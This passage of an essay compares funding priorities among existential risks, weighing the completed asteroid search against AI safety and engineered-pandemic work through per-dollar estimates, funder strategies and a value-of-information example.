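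The asteroid search looks much weaker as a way to prevent extinction. Even if every impact by an asteroid over 10 km wide would end humanity, and people could deflect all of them, the search lowered the risk of extinction by less than 0.00007 percentage points. The next table shows what share of a likelier danger another $70 million would have to remove to lower the risk of extinction by the same amount.

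| Danger | Whose estimate | Share that $70 million would have to remove |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Ord, 10% | 0.0007% |
| AI | Superforecasters, 0.4% | 0.02% |
| Engineered disease | Ord, 1 in 30 | 0.002% |
| Engineered disease | Superforecasters, 0.01% | 0.7% |

An AI safety project needs to remove only a tiny share of the danger from AI to match the asteroid search per dollar, even on the superforecasters' low estimate. Coefficient Giving's funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, more than twice what the asteroid search cost. If that $157 million removes even a two-thousandth of the danger, it does more per dollar to prevent extinction than the asteroid search did, on either estimate. For engineered disease, the required share depends more on whose estimate we accept. On the superforecasters' figure, a $70 million project would have to remove almost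 a hundredth of the danger, which is much harder.

But nobody can measure what share of the danger from AI the $157 million removed, or prove that it removed any. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found and estimate how many are left. We can therefore check the small benefit of the asteroid search, but not the possibly much larger benefit of the spending on AI risk. People who distrust speculative estimates have some reason to prefer the asteroid search, though they would have to distrust those estimates very strongly to consider it the better protection against extinction.

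The success of the search also weakened the case for spending more. Coefficient Giving's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013) notes that NASA had found all the near-Earth asteroids as large as the one thought to have killed the dinosaurs. It also cites a 2010 estimate that the remaining danger was equivalent to fewer than 100 deaths a year. If we value each life at $9 million, as in Martin and Pindyck's example, removing all of that danger would be worth less than $900 million a year worldwide. That may well justify some further search for smaller asteroids. By late 2022 astronomers had found only about 40% of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth objects over 140 metres wide, but telescopes that governments have already paid for should find most of the others.

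The formula for scale, solvability and neglectedness gives a stricter answer if we care only about existential risk. Suppose that Ord's figures are right, that doubling the roughly $1.5 billion spent each year on engineered pandemics would remove a tenth of that risk, and that doubling the spending on asteroids would remove half of theirs. The next dollar would then do equal good in both fields only if the world were spending about $225,000 a year on asteroids. NASA alone spends far more than that. Even if work on asteroids were a hundred times as effective as assumed, the next dollar would do more good there only if annual spending on it were below about $23 million.

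These figures might understate natural dangers. *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks* (Baum, 2022) argues that researchers have relied too heavily on humanity's survival of natural hazards so far. That record is good evidence against frequent extinctions, but weaker evidence about whether a modern civilisation would recover from a supervolcano or a severe solar storm, since our ancestors didn't depend on power grids. If Baum is right, some natural hazards deserve more attention, but Ord's figures would need a very large correction to make asteroids a priority over engineered disease.

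### The case for concentrating

If one danger seems far likelier than the rest, the obvious plan is to concentrate on it. In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people make the arrival of highly capable AI go well. It expects that arrival to be one of the most important events in history, thinks it could happen soon, and says fewer than 10,000 people are working to reduce the risks. It also thinks AI will affect every other problem on its list, so work on making AI go well could reduce several dangers at once.

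Concentrating on one danger also builds expertise. A small team that studies it for years can spot opportunities that a general adviser would miss. In 2019, for example, Coefficient Giving made an early grant of $250,000 to a student AI safety project that became a training programme with around 100 places in each round. A funder with a passing interest in AI would probably not have found the project.

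An organisation that focuses on one area learns less about everything else. 80,000 Hours says it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, and its views on them are unlikely to stay current. If one of those problems became much more dangerous, or much cheaper to solve, 80,000 Hours might not notice. This matters less as long as other organisations keep monitoring those problems.

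### The case for spreading effort

The plan that gives humanity the best overall chance of survival may spend nothing on some dangers, even when their probabilities are uncertain. People often defend spreading effort by saying that nobody should put all their eggs in one basket. That advice comes from investing, where a gain on one share makes up for a loss on another. It doesn't apply directly to existential risk, because surviving an asteroid doesn't make up for dying in a pandemic.

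Diminishing returns and the chance to learn are better reasons for spreading effort. 80,000 Hours gives both as reasons for not wanting all its readers to work on its top problem. Someone who explores a new field, for example, can discover opportunities for others to take up. 80,000 Hours also thinks a person may have 100 times as much impact in a job that suits them better, which could easily outweigh a moderate difference between two dangers.

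Large funders run out of good ways to spend money in a field sooner than individuals do. Coefficient Giving warns in its letter that its AI funding may not rise dramatically in 2026, because its staff have limited time and some will be helping to build new organisations that can use more money later. When a field can't use another $100 million well this year, the realistic alternative may be to spend it on a smaller danger where it can help now.

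Disagreement about values is another reason to divide effort. Coefficient Giving divides its resources between several moral outlooks, a policy it calls worldview diversification. It committed $175 million for 2026 to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, and later raised this to $1 billion. A funder that cared only about existential risk would be unlikely to do this. Worldview diversification is a reason to divide effort between preventing extinction and helping people alive today, but a much weaker reason to divide it between asteroids and AI, since the same moral outlook covers both.

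Decision analysis has a standard method for putting a value on learning. It compares the best choice people can make now with the choices they could make if they knew the answer to a question they are unsure about. The risk researcher Anthony Barrett (2017) applied this method to global catastrophes, using asteroids and nuclear war as examples.

Suppose a funder can either take 1.2 percentage points off danger A or halve danger B. It thinks B is equally likely to have a probability of 0.2% or 3.8%, with an average of 2%. Leaving aside the small overlap between the dangers, halving B gains 1 point on average, so the funder should choose A. But if a study first revealed the true size of B, the funder would switch whenever B turned out to be large:

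| What the study finds | Best choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| B is 0.2% | Work on A | 1.2 points |
| B is 3.8% | Work on B | 1.9 points |
| Average | | 1.55 points |

The study is therefore worth up to 0.35 points, even though B looks like the worse choice today. If the funder already knew that B was between 1.9% and 2.1%, the study would be worth nothing for this decision, because no result could change it. Research into a rare danger is most useful when people are unsure how rare it is and could act on the answer.

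There is a case for giving most of the money to the likelier dangers and keeping a small amount for rare ones, to pay for research and cheap projects with a clear end. The amount for rare dangers can vary from year to year. For example, a funder could have paid for the search for large asteroids, then moved most of that money elsewhere once astronomers had found nearly all of them.
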